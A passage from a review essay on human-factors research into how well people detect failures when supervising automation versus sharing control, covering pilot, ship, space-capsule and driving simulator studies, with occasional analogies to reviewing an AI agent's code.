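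The condition about workload has weaker support. Ephrath and Curry did find that workload was lowest when the pilot only monitored and highest when he was actively flying (Gawron's review mistakenly reports the reverse). But they separated the effects of workload and role, and role still had the dominant effect on detection. Workload alone therefore can't explain why their result differed from Young's.

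Wickens and Kessel varied workload by adding a second task, and its effect on the controllers' advantage over the monitors differed in each experiment. In a conference paper with three participants, they reported that the advantage grew. With five participants, it did not change, and hit rates fell by about ten percentage points in both roles. With 18, the second task hurt the controllers more than the monitors, though the controllers still did better.

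One reason may be that the kind of work matters more than the amount. Gawron describes another experiment, from 1980, in which the second task was either mental arithmetic or more tracking. Monitors became worse at detecting failures only when the second task was arithmetic, and controllers only when it was tracking. Wickens and Kessel concluded that monitors depend on perception and thought, which arithmetic also requires, while controllers depend on the processes that produce movement. A manual task can therefore have little effect on a supervisor's ability to detect failures, while a task she has to think about can badly distract her.

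An older and larger study, *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968), tested controlling when it provides no cue. In the study, 18 commercial airline pilots flew 702 approaches in a Boeing 707 simulator. On most approaches, one of the captain's instruments failed. The pilot either monitored a working autopilot or flew one axis by hand, which was pitch (nose up or down) or roll (banking left or right). Each figure below is the number of failures missed out of 54.

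| What failed | Flying pitch by hand | Flying roll by hand | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main attitude display, with a warning flag | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Heading and runway alignment display, with a flag | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Radar altimeter, with a flag | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Attitude reading that drifted, with no flag | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Total (out of 216) | 24 | 34 | 2 |

Monitors missed 1% of the failures, while pilots flying by hand missed 11% or 16%. A pilot who controls pitch needs to know his height, and pilots controlling pitch missed only 2 altimeter failures, against 10 for pilots controlling roll. A pilot who controls roll needs the alignment display, and pilots controlling roll missed fewer of its failures than pilots controlling pitch. Vreuls and colleagues thought that pilots probably scanned the instruments differently depending on what they were flying. Controlling seems to have directed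 their attention towards what the manual task required and away from everything else, although monitors did at least as well on every instrument.

This comparison has a serious flaw. Pilots flew by hand only because part of the autopilot had failed earlier in the same approach, so the instrument failure was always their second problem, whereas it was the first for monitors. Some of the difference may come from dealing with two failures in quick succession, close to the ground. Monitors also did not always identify the failures they noticed. They overlooked only two of the 216 failures but responded incorrectly to 27.

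### A newer test with airline pilots

Rouse wrote his conditions after the main results were known, so those results can't properly test them, but a more recent experiment can. It grew out of concern about autopilots that hide a failure by correcting for it. *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (Van den Eijkel, 2023) gives the example of a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot steered against the resulting roll, so the crew did not see how close the aircraft was to going out of control. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

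Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, put 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft. Each pilot met two gradual problems, once when flying by hand and once with the autopilot on. In one, an engine lost power over a minute, and in the other, ice built up and slowly pushed the nose upwards. The researchers told the pilots that they were evaluating the simulator's realism, and mixed in other flights to make the problems harder to recognise.

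Pilots took about 20 seconds on average to notice the engine failure, whether they were flying by hand or monitoring the autopilot, but they noticed it through different cues. With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 noticed a falling reading on an engine gauge. When flying by hand, 13 noticed the aircraft's motion and the need to correct it.

No gauge showed the ice. Pilots flying by hand noticed it about eight seconds sooner on average (70 seconds, against 78 with the autopilot on), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. More importantly, with the autopilot on, 8 of the 20 pilots failed to notice the ice before the aircraft began to stall, compared with 2 when flying by hand.

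These results support and refine Rouse's point about cues. Controlling seems to help when it provides a cue that the monitor lacks, and the advantage disappears when an instrument provides equally good information. The experiment provides less evidence about workload, which the researchers did not vary separately.

The two late detections during manual flight also give some support to the idea that people can correct a fault without noticing it. Van den Eijkel and colleagues think these pilots had been countering the ice subconsciously, by pushing forward or adjusting the trim, the setting that holds the nose steady without pressure on the controls. Other pilots deliberately stopped correcting for a moment to see what the aircraft would do, a test that a monitor can't carry out without taking over.

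Pilots who kept their hands on the control column were also more likely to notice the ice. Of these 13 pilots, 11 noticed it before the stall, compared with 1 of the other 7, and they noticed it 23 seconds earlier on average. The simulated autopilot moved the column as it steered, so a monitor could feel the corrections that kept the flight looking normal. The pilots chose where to put their hands, and more careful pilots may have been more likely to hold the column, so touch may not account for the whole difference. But the result suggests that a supervisor can recover much of a controller's advantage if the supervisor can perceive how much the machine is correcting.

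### How conspicuous the failure is

The kind of failure can matter more than the person's role. Vreuls and colleagues also made the autopilot itself fail. In a "softover" failure, it slowly moved the controls when it should not have, and in a passive failure, it stopped responding. Pilots missed 5 of 216 softover failures and 39 of 216 passive ones. Without any added warning system, they took about 7 seconds to respond to a softover failure and 16 to a passive one.

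These failures resemble an AI agent's errors more closely than a changing stick does, because the system doing the work is what fails. They also suggest that people notice a wrong action more easily than a missing one. To detect a passive failure, the pilot has to know that the autopilot should have acted at that moment and notice that it did not.

A warning helped pilots much more when it identified the failure. A general caution light reduced missed passive failures from 21 of 72 to 16 of 72 and hardly changed the response time. A panel that showed which axis had failed, with a button to disconnect it, reduced misses to 2. With the caution light alone, pilots knew that something was wrong but still had to search for it, and they sometimes blamed a part that was working.

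Other studies in Gawron's review found similar results. In simulator tests, 24 pilots took 1 to 5 seconds to respond when the autopilot suddenly rolled the aircraft, but between 13 seconds and more than 4 minutes when an attitude indicator slowly drifted. Such differences are much larger than any difference between roles in these experiments, so a comparison of roles can be badly misleading if one group faces failures that are easier to notice.

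Most of this research concerns steering, but one experiment that Gawron describes involved diagnosis. Thirty students of maritime studies handled faults on a simulated ship with a computer's help. Some had to enter values before the computer gave its advice. For the others, it diagnosed the fault automatically. The advice was the same, but the students with the automatic system took more incorrect actions. When the researchers removed both systems, the students who had entered values solved problems in a more structured way. This is rare evidence that taking part may help in tasks other than steering. However, the study measured how the students handled faults, not whether they noticed that the computer was wrong.

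### Short tasks with frequent failures

All these experiments are small by modern standards. The 1977 result comes from five people, and each group in the transfer experiment had about six. The participants in both were young men at one university. Studies with larger samples of professional pilots used different aircraft, failures and measures, so nobody can simply pool the results. Gawron calls the research "both sparse and contradictory".

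The frequency of failures is a more fundamental problem. In the Wickens and Kessel experiments, failures occurred about every 30 seconds in two-and-a-half-minute trials. Vreuls and colleagues note that their pilots must soon have realised that something would fail on every approach. Even in the 2025 experiment, which disguised its purpose, pilots met several problems in one session of up to three hours, and the researchers thought the pilots were probably more alert than usual.

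People report failures more readily when failures are common. In the 1977 experiment, about one six-second window in five contained a failure, and monitors caught 69%. A monitor with the same sensitivity, who gave misses and false alarms the same relative importance, would catch about 6% if only one window in 100 contained a failure and he adjusted his criterion perfectly to that rate. Real people don't adjust perfectly, and they can take a second look before raising an alarm, so the 6% is not a forecast. But the calculation shows that a hit rate from an experiment with frequent failures can't be carried over to a machine that rarely fails, even if the person watches just as closely.

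A monitor may lose interest and watch less closely when failures are rare, whereas a controller has something to do whether or not anything fails. Short experiments with many failures therefore probably make monitoring look more effective than it usually is. They are least informative about the most common kind of supervision, in which nothing has gone wrong for hours and the person has good reason to expect that nothing will.

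## Experiments on watching reliable automation

Mackworth's clock test of 1948 is the classic study of watching for something that rarely happens. Observers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. They caught fewer double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch a quiet display for more than half an hour comes from the same line of research.

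Observers in the clock test had no machine that might catch the double steps for them. People who supervise automation have a further reason to stop looking, because the machine is usually right. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* therefore distinguishes the decline of attention over time from the complacency of operators who work with highly reliable systems. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of *automation complacency* share three conditions: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some normative rate, and performs worse as a result.

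*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports an experiment in which 16 volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory supervised automation of varying reliability. The researchers expected people's minds to wander more when the automation was more reliable, but they found that mind wandering did not depend on reliability. Sixteen people are too few to settle whether the two are related.

### Monitoring engines while flying

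The first experimental evidence of complacency came from a simplified flight simulation on a desktop computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine handled a third task, monitoring for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions without alerting participants, who had to catch them themselves.

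For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. Some of them had a consistently poor routine, so the consistency of the routine seems to have mattered as well as its quality.

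Gawron mentions a related experiment in which people caught fewer automation failures when the automation was more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a similar result and adds that even people with unreliable automation caught fewer errors than people working by hand.

Another study with the same kind of simulation, which Gawron also summarises, measured the size of the gap. People detected 70% of malfunctions when they watched the engines themselves, but less than 40% of the malfunctions left to them when automation did the watching. Pilots detected less than 60%.

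The groups in this comparison differ in how often they have to act, without the added difference in the tracking experiments, where only one group could feel the control stick. However, the people working by hand had no machine to check. They were catching engine faults, while the supervisors were catching faults that a machine had missed.

Gawron's summary gives no false alarm rates, so the gap could also reflect reluctance to report. If people working by hand raised false alarms in 5% of quiet periods, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 2.2. If automation made them more cautious without changing their sensitivity, a fall in hits from 70% to 40% would come with a fall in false alarms from 5% to 0.8%. Such caution would make sense, because the malfunctions that get past the routine are rarer.

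A result from 1993 makes it less likely that people had merely become reluctant to report failures. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable. Reluctance to report should have persisted without the other tasks. The more natural explanation is that people who also had to steer and manage fuel stopped looking at the part of the display that didn't seem to need their attention.

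Research for the US Navy suggests how that happens. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, describes an experiment in which people got better at a classification task when a separate steering task became more demanding, with no significant change in their steering. They seem to have treated the two tasks as one job and shifted effort between them, and an automated task that rarely requires intervention is an obvious one to shift effort away from.

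### Ten minutes of manual work

If people neglect a task because they no longer do it, giving it back to them for a while might help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using three half-hour sessions with the same three tasks. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed it back to the automation. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly took over. Control groups left the engine task to the automation throughout.

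Everyone detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that took over manually for ten minutes detected significantly more failures than before once the automation was back in control.

Lost skill is an unlikely explanation, because people would hardly forget how to read an engine gauge in forty minutes and then relearn it in ten minutes of manual work. Manual work may instead have reminded them how often engines malfunction, since they had to deal with every malfunction themselves. It also broke up a monotonous session. The control groups had no comparable interruption, so a short unrelated task might have worked as well.

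Later experiments support the idea but show a smaller and less certain benefit. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled 35 studies of systems in which control shifts between person and machine during the work. Measures of safety and failure handling improved by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.05 to 0.55). This average mixes comparisons with fixed automation and with fully manual work, and it combines detecting failures with recovering from them. It therefore can't show how much detection improves when a supervisor temporarily returns to manual work.

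Johnson also found the smallest and least consistent gains when the system shifted control because the person was doing badly, although that trigger had worked in 1996. None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term, but two tested manual performance afterwards. One found no difference between shifting and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after shifting automation.

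Supervisors can also watch more actively without taking over any of the machine's work. Idaszak and Hulin (1989), in *Active Participation in Highly Automated Systems*, had 112 students monitor a simulated process in pairs while a nature film played beside them. They told half the students to learn how the process behaved and to adjust its components before any alarm went off. They told the others that alarms would signal any problem, so there was no need to watch the screen constantly.

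The active students took an average of 6.7 seconds to notice that a component had reached its limit, compared with 8.8 for the passive students, and 3.1 seconds to notice an alarm, compared with 4.8. Timing for limits stopped at ten seconds, so the passive students can't have noticed many of them promptly. However, the passive students scored twice as high on questions about the film.

When the students drew the process from memory, the two groups' drawings barely differed. The active students therefore probably did better because they looked more often, not because they had a better internal model of the process, although Idaszak and Hulin suspect that drawings are a poor test of what an operator knows. The passive students had done roughly what the experimenters told them, so the result shows how much the instructions given to a supervisor matter. This is relevant to an employer who tells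 reviewers that the tests will catch any problem.

### How much of the task the machine does

Many arrangements fall between manual work and pure supervision. Researchers describe them by the *degree of automation*, which rises as the machine takes over more of a task's four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A high degree could leave a person *out of the loop*, no longer taking part in control or sure what the system is doing.

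*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an influential early test by Endsley and Kiris (1995). People made decisions in a planning task with support from an automated system, then had to work without it. They decided more slowly once the support was gone, and the decline was largest in the group whose expert system had needed only their consent. This and similar results encouraged the view that a medium degree of automation is best, because it helps with the work and still keeps the person involved.

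A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 such experiments. It ranked the conditions within each experiment from less to more automation and calculated how consistently each outcome rose or fell as automation increased. The measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher outcome value and −1 if it always goes with a lower one.

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Average tau |
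|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation has broken down | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |

The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. Losses seemed most likely when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, roughly the point where a person stops deciding between steps and becomes a supervisor. Johnson, too, treats this trade-off as established for fixed automation.

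Little of the table bears on whether supervisors miss more errors. The second row records how well people did the job by hand once the automation had stopped working. That bears on Bainbridge's worry about taking over, but not much on error detection, because a machine that has stopped altogether is not hard to notice. The third row is more relevant, because some experiments counted accepting a wrong recommendation as a loss of awareness, but it mixes such errors with tests of what people knew. Tau also reflects only the direction and consistency of each effect, so a tiny loss counts the same as a disastrous one.

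Experiments in which the automation gives wrong advice are more relevant to error detection, but their results conflict. Manzey and colleagues describe a study of pilots dealing with ice on the wings or tail. Some had an aid that identified the kind of icing, and others had one that also recommended what to do. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse with either aid than with none, and worst with the one that recommended actions. They often followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. But in a simulated process-control task, people checked diagnoses for longer when the machine would act on its own unless they vetoed it. That system also gave them a fixed period in which to object, so they may have checked for longer because they had the time.

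### A wrong diagnosis in a space capsule

Manzey and colleagues then ran the comparison themselves, with 56 engineering students who looked after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or stuck, or a sensor broke, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair. One group did everything by hand. The other three had an aid that always supplied a diagnosis, but they differed in what happened after the diagnosis. These students could check the diagnosis against gauges and graphs, and the researchers had warned them that it might be wrong.

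The aid made 18 correct diagnoses in a row during the main experiment. The next was wrong.

| What the machine did | Average time to the correct repair order | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Control of oxygen by hand, before and after using the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 | Improved |
| Diagnosed it and listed what to do | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 | Improved |
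| Diagnosed it and, once the student agreed, did the rest | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 | Slightly worse |

In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

The experiment reproduces the trade-off between routine work and later manual control. Students with the most automated aid were fastest while it worked, but they alone failed to get better at keeping the oxygen level steady by hand. Their ability to diagnose faults did not suffer. Error detection depended far more on whether the aid gave a diagnosis at all than on how much work it did afterwards. With only 14 people in each group, a difference of 20 percentage points between the aids could easily have gone undetected. The gap between 13 correct answers in 14 without an aid and about 8 in 14 with one was unlikely to be missed.

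A person who receives a finished diagnosis and then carries out the repair has a collaborative role by the definition used here, but she starts work after any error in the diagnosis has been made. She can operate the valves without working out what is wrong with them. This may explain why the less automated aids offered no visible protection.

It would also fit Kerstholt and Passenier's (2000) experiment with maritime students, in which those who had to enter values before getting the computer's advice took fewer wrong actions. They entered the values before the diagnosis, so they had already handled the evidence when the advice arrived. The comparison is loose because that advice was not deliberately wrong, but it suggests that taking part helps most when the person does the stage where the machine might fail, or a stage just before it. A programmer who decides how her comparison page should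 look while the AI writes the price calculation is taking part, but her work would not expose a wrong price.

### Looking without noticing

Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 7 had not checked it. The other 11 had opened every gauge they needed to check it, and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis.

The time students spent on each reading was more informative than which readings they opened. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, perhaps because the mismatch made them stop, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

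Manzey and colleagues then tested 88 more students, all using the most automated aid. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, six of them without checking it completely. Of the five who did check completely, four could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow on the screen was much lower. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. By contrast, among the 77 who caught the error, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

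Five people is a small sample for a general claim, but the result agrees with the first experiment. It also undermines a common way of measuring vigilance, because a log of which files a reviewer opened does not show whether she noticed anything in them.

The second experiment also varied whether the students had already seen a wrong diagnosis. Half of them saw one at the very start of the session, and the other half saw none before the final wrong diagnosis.

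| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | A failure at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed it | 0 of 22 followed it |
| 20 | 3 of 22 followed it | 2 of 22 followed it |

Overall, 9 of the 44 students without an earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, against 2 of the 44 who had seen one. Among those who worked with the aid for two hours, an early failure also led students to check more of the necessary readings (97%, against 92% for the rest). The students who had seen a failure slowly regained trust in the aid as it went on being right, but they kept checking.

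A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make people more likely to accept the wrong one. In this task, complacency was already present after five correct diagnoses and did not increase over the next fifteen. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that two hours in an experiment poorly represent two years on the job. Participants also had no reason to be bored with the work.

False alarms may also keep people checking but slow them down. In Kerstholt and Passenier's other experiment, which Gawron describes, 39 maritime students diagnosed disturbances on a simulated ship. When some alarms were false, the students looked at the automated systems more often but took longer to solve problems. They dealt with one problem at a time and could lose track of the others.

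### Whether two monitors see more than one

Safety-critical organisations often add a second supervisor because one may look at an error without noticing it. If each independently misses one error in ten, both should miss the same error only one time in a hundred. A series of experiments in Berlin tested whether people still check independently when they know about each other.

In the most informative of these experiments, reported in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 people three tasks from an imaginary chemical plant. One task was to check 144 decisions by an automatic system in 48 minutes, opening two readings for each. Some participants worked alone. Others met a partner and were told that this person would check the same decisions at the next desk and that only the team's result counted.

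People working alone fully checked an average of 112 decisions (78%), while those with a partner checked 85 (59%). Psychologists call this reduced effort social loafing, and it got slightly worse with time. People working alone checked slightly more as they went on, so 48 minutes of supervision need not wear people down, at least when they have other tasks.

At least one member of each pair checked 125 decisions on average. This was not statistically significantly different from the 112 checked by people working alone, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. However, pairs left about 40% fewer decisions unchecked than people working alone (19 against 32), and an experiment of this size could easily fail to confirm a real gain of that kind. If both partners had checked independently and as diligently as someone working alone, they would have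 covered about 137 decisions. On these estimates, loafing removed roughly half of what the second person could have added.

The automatic system never made a mistake in this experiment, so the experiment measured checking, not detection. The two may differ a good deal, since many of Manzey's students checked without noticing the failure. Cymek and colleagues also review studies that did include failures. In earlier Berlin experiments, people who thought they had a partner checked less and were more likely to miss failures. Two studies outside Berlin compared teams with individuals directly and found no clear advantage for teams.

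Breast screening looks more encouraging, since second readers found cancers that first readers had missed. One difference is that a second reader has to make a decision about every mammogram, whereas the Berlin participants could skip a decision, hoping their partner was looking. Making each person responsible for their own decision on every case seems to protect against missed errors better than having them share responsibility.

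Letting partners talk does not clearly solve the problem either. In Idaszak and Hulin's experiment, conversation slowed alarm detection. Active pairs made about twice as many remarks about the task as passive pairs, who often talked about other things. When the system broke down, the active pairs who discussed the fault gave the most plausible diagnoses and the passive pairs who discussed it gave the least plausible, though this pattern was only marginally significant.

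### Whether checking less is a mistake

A supervisor who rarely checks a reliable machine may be making good use of her time. Checking costs effort, and most checks find nothing. By the definition of complacency, she is complacent only if she checks less than she should, so someone has to work out how much that is. In the simplest case, a check is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the machine has made an error, *q* the chance that a check catches it, *L* the loss from a missed error and *c* the cost of checking. If a check takes a minute and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error costs ten hours of repair work, checking pays when the machine is wrong more than once in 480 cases. With a machine that errs once in a thousand, a supervisor with no other reason to check should leave it alone.

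People seem to check less when checking takes more effort. The students in Manzey's experiment looked at 98% of the necessary evidence when a diagnosis took two readings to confirm, and at 91% when confirming it also required them to intervene in the system. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators may stop tracking a machine's performance and rely on their earlier opinion of it, which could be a sensible way to save effort. This is a conjecture, because the study's participants had only one task.

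The objection is a good one against the engine-monitoring experiments. Participants also had to steer an aircraft and manage fuel, so a low hit rate does not prove that they looked too rarely. To call them complacent in the strict sense, we would need to know how much they valued each task.

Rational choice is a weaker explanation for the students who opened every gauge and noticed nothing. A rational supervisor would have skipped the check or done it properly, because the students' approach took the full effort of checking and brought none of the benefit, whatever the error rate.

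She would also need to know how often the machine is wrong, and a supervisor learns this mainly from the errors she catches. Suppose an AI agent makes a mistake in 5% of its jobs and its supervisor catches 40% of those mistakes. If the rest never come to light, she sees errors in 2% of jobs. If she then relaxes and catches only 20%, she sees errors in 1%, and the agent appears to have improved. Each decision to check less is reasonable given what she knows, but her checking falls further below what the true error rate warrants. An early failure, or one that somebody plants and later reveals, interrupts this process because it gives her evidence that does not depend on her vigilance.

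A supervisor who checks less may be acting rationally, and so not be to blame, but the errors she doesn't check for still get through. The same reasoning gives a reason to expect more checking from a collaborator. If she has just worked with the relevant evidence, a check might take her ten seconds instead of a minute. In the example above, checking would then be worth her time even if the machine erred only once in 2,880 cases.

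## Driving experiments on shared steering and silent failures

A driver can check a car's automation with almost no extra effort if they both steer at the same time. Under *haptic shared control*, both apply force to the steering wheel continuously. The driver feels which way the automation is steering and can overrule it by pushing harder or go along with it by relaxing. Under *traded control*, one of them steers until the other takes over. While the automation steers, the driver watches the road and takes the wheel or presses a button if something goes wrong.

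Shared control resembles the collaborative role, because the driver contributes to every movement of the car. Traded control puts the driver in the supervisory role whenever the automation is steering. Researchers can connect the same automation to the wheel in either way, so they can compare the roles without changing what the automation can do. Few have done so, according to *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), a debate between colleagues. Abbink argues that shared control keeps drivers able to catch the automation's errors, and de Winter argues that shared control creates problems of its own.

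### When the guidance stops or is wrong

Both sides of the debate cite a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), in which the steering automation silently failed just before a curve. Drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, while all those who had been supervising the automation left the road.

This result shows a large difference in safety, but it may not show one in error detection. Drivers with shared control were already helping to turn the wheel in every curve, so they could get through this one by steering as usual, without noticing that the automation had failed.

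She might well not notice. De Winter points out that a driver who closely follows the automation's intended path may feel no force from it, so she would feel little change when it stops. A failure that changes the force should be easier to feel. In *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022), a simulated camera failed to detect the car ahead, and an accelerator pedal that had been resisting the driver's foot became softer. Under full automation, the same failure made the pedal go down by itself.

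In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) tested wrong guidance more systematically. They had 11 people steer a simulated vehicle along a track with ten obstacles on its centre line. On each run, they hid two obstacles from the automation and two others from the driver. When the automation could not detect an obstacle, it kept steering for the centre line, and so towards the obstacle.

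Participants drove with shared steering, with an "Autopilot" that they could switch off with a button, and with an "Active Safety" system that left the steering to them but took over when it predicted a collision. The table gives the number of collisions.

| Obstacle | Shared steering | Autopilot | Active Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to both | 1 of 198 | 5 of 198 | 3 of 198 |
| Hidden from the automation | 2 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
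| Hidden from the driver | 3 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 19 of 66 |

The second row is the test of error detection, and it shows no advantage for shared steering. In two cases, the vehicle hit an obstacle that the driver could see and the guidance ignored. But drivers avoided nearly every obstacle in both roles, so a difference would have been hard to detect. They also knew that the automation would miss two obstacles on each 90-second run, which gave them good reason to watch for obstacles.

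The third row works like a test of false alarms, because the automation was right to swerve but the driver saw an empty road and could wrongly resist. Drivers with shared steering or Autopilot rarely resisted with bad results. The many collisions under Active Safety probably happened because drivers fought a sudden swerve they saw no reason for.

Drivers did respond slightly earlier with shared steering. When the automation missed an obstacle and the driver avoided it, the vehicle began to swerve an average of 9.7 metres before the obstacle, compared with 8.3 metres with Autopilot. At the simulator's fixed speed, the difference is about a seventh of a second, and some of it may be because drivers using Autopilot had to press a button first.

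A driver can also stop contributing while her hands stay on the wheel. In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior*, Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021) had 18 people make double lane changes in a simulator. Distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the steering guidance when its strength was fixed. The guidance was useful, so following it was not a mistake, but a driver with a looser grip would presumably follow wrong guidance further before resisting it.

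Guidance may also lead drivers to take more risk. De Winter cites a simulator study in which people drove at 113.3 km/h with shared steering and 105.7 km/h without it. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the faster drivers would need about 15% more road to brake to a stop. That extra distance could cancel the benefit of noticing a failure slightly sooner.

### Twenty-four drivers and a motorcyclist

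*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison of the two kinds of steering. Its 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and controlled only the steering of a car travelling at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane country road. On each trip of less than two minutes, they had to overtake nine slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming traffic.

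After one manual trip, each participant made four trips with shared control and four with traded control, in random order. Under traded control, a light push on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the automation began to take it back one second after the driver stopped pushing. At some point on every automated trip, the automation steered across a motorcyclist's path, as if it had not detected him. No warning sounded, and the car would hit him unless the driver intervened.

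George and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations of each measure.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure began | 1.33 shorter |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 longer |
| Strongest force the driver used | 0.57 lower |
| Number of interventions | 1.37 higher |
| Conflict between the driver's and the automation's steering forces | No clear difference |
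| Smoothness, steering reversals and distance from the automation's path | No clear difference |
| Feeling of responsibility | No clear difference |

Drivers with shared control therefore reacted sooner and kept a larger safety margin. The paper doesn't report the number of collisions, so it can't show whether either mode prevented more.

The difference in reaction time is the largest result that bears on error detection, but it is hard to interpret. Under shared control, the clock stopped when the driver's force began to oppose the automation's. Under traded control, it stopped when the driver gained authority over the steering. A driver who is holding the wheel straight opposes the automation as soon as it starts to turn, before she has noticed anything. Some of the faster reaction times may therefore reflect the driver's existing grip on the wheel rather than a response to an error. The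 count of interventions has a similar problem because its definition also differed between modes.

Time to collision (how long the car and the motorcycle would take to collide if neither changed course or speed) is a fairer measure because both modes used the same one. It favours shared control only modestly, with a p-value of 0.03 that would not remain significant after a standard correction for the eight comparisons of driving behaviour. Time to collision also depends on how well drivers steered after noticing the failure, not just how soon they noticed it.

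George and colleagues expected shared control to produce less conflict in the steering forces, but it did not. Drivers felt highly responsible in both modes, though the trips were evidently not equally safe. In their comments, some drivers described their responsibility as supervising under traded control and correcting under shared control.

Feeling in control was no better a guide to how quickly drivers reacted. They reported more control on trips where they had reacted later, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. This may be because a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which makes the driver more aware of having acted.

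The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from the student and research community at one university. Both steering modes were deliberately simple, without the warnings or adaptive guidance that a commercial system might have. The instructions told drivers that the automation might detect objects wrongly and cause collisions. George and colleagues therefore treat the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method, not as general findings about drivers.

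Each participant also met eight failures in about 14 minutes of automated driving. As in the laboratory experiments, this high frequency probably made supervision look more effective than it usually is. But with rarer failures, drivers with shared control might also loosen their grip, as Wang's distracted drivers did.

### Eyes on the obstacle

The best evidence on a rarer failure comes from a real car on a Swedish test track. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes as it followed another car. Then the car in front swerved, revealing either a garbage bag or an inflatable car in the lane about three seconds ahead. In two of the three experiments, with 76 drivers in total, the automation neither braked nor gave a warning.

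Of these 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. The car had reminded drivers to watch the road whenever they looked away too much, and all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on it in the last two seconds. The researchers had told them beforehand that the automation could not handle every object in the lane, and 60 had received classroom training on its limits.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes either. Of the 30 drivers who had to do so, 9 crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to take their hands off (26%). The requirement did not turn supervision into shared control, because the automation still did the steering.

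Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined videos of the same 76 drivers to find out where the delay arose. They timed when each driver first looked surprised, put a hand on the wheel, and began to steer. They also compared drivers who said afterwards that they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle with drivers who said they had not.

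| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Looked surprised (median) | 7.6 seconds before the obstacle | 7.3 seconds before |
| Began to steer (median) | 1.1 seconds before | 1.9 seconds before |
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, because the obstacle had been briefly visible from a crest before the car in front hid it again. The trusting drivers then steered 0.8 seconds later, or about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Nearly all the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

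Drivers can therefore be paying attention and still respond late because they expect the automation to act. These drivers saw the obstacle before there was an error to detect, since the automation was in error only once it should have started to swerve or brake and had not. A driver who expects it to act has to wait to see whether it will, and by the time she can tell, she may have no time left to respond. Someone driving by hand never has to wait for that evidence. A programmer could face the same difficulty when she watches an AI agent write her price calculation and sees no currency conversion, because she may assume that the agent will add it in a later step.

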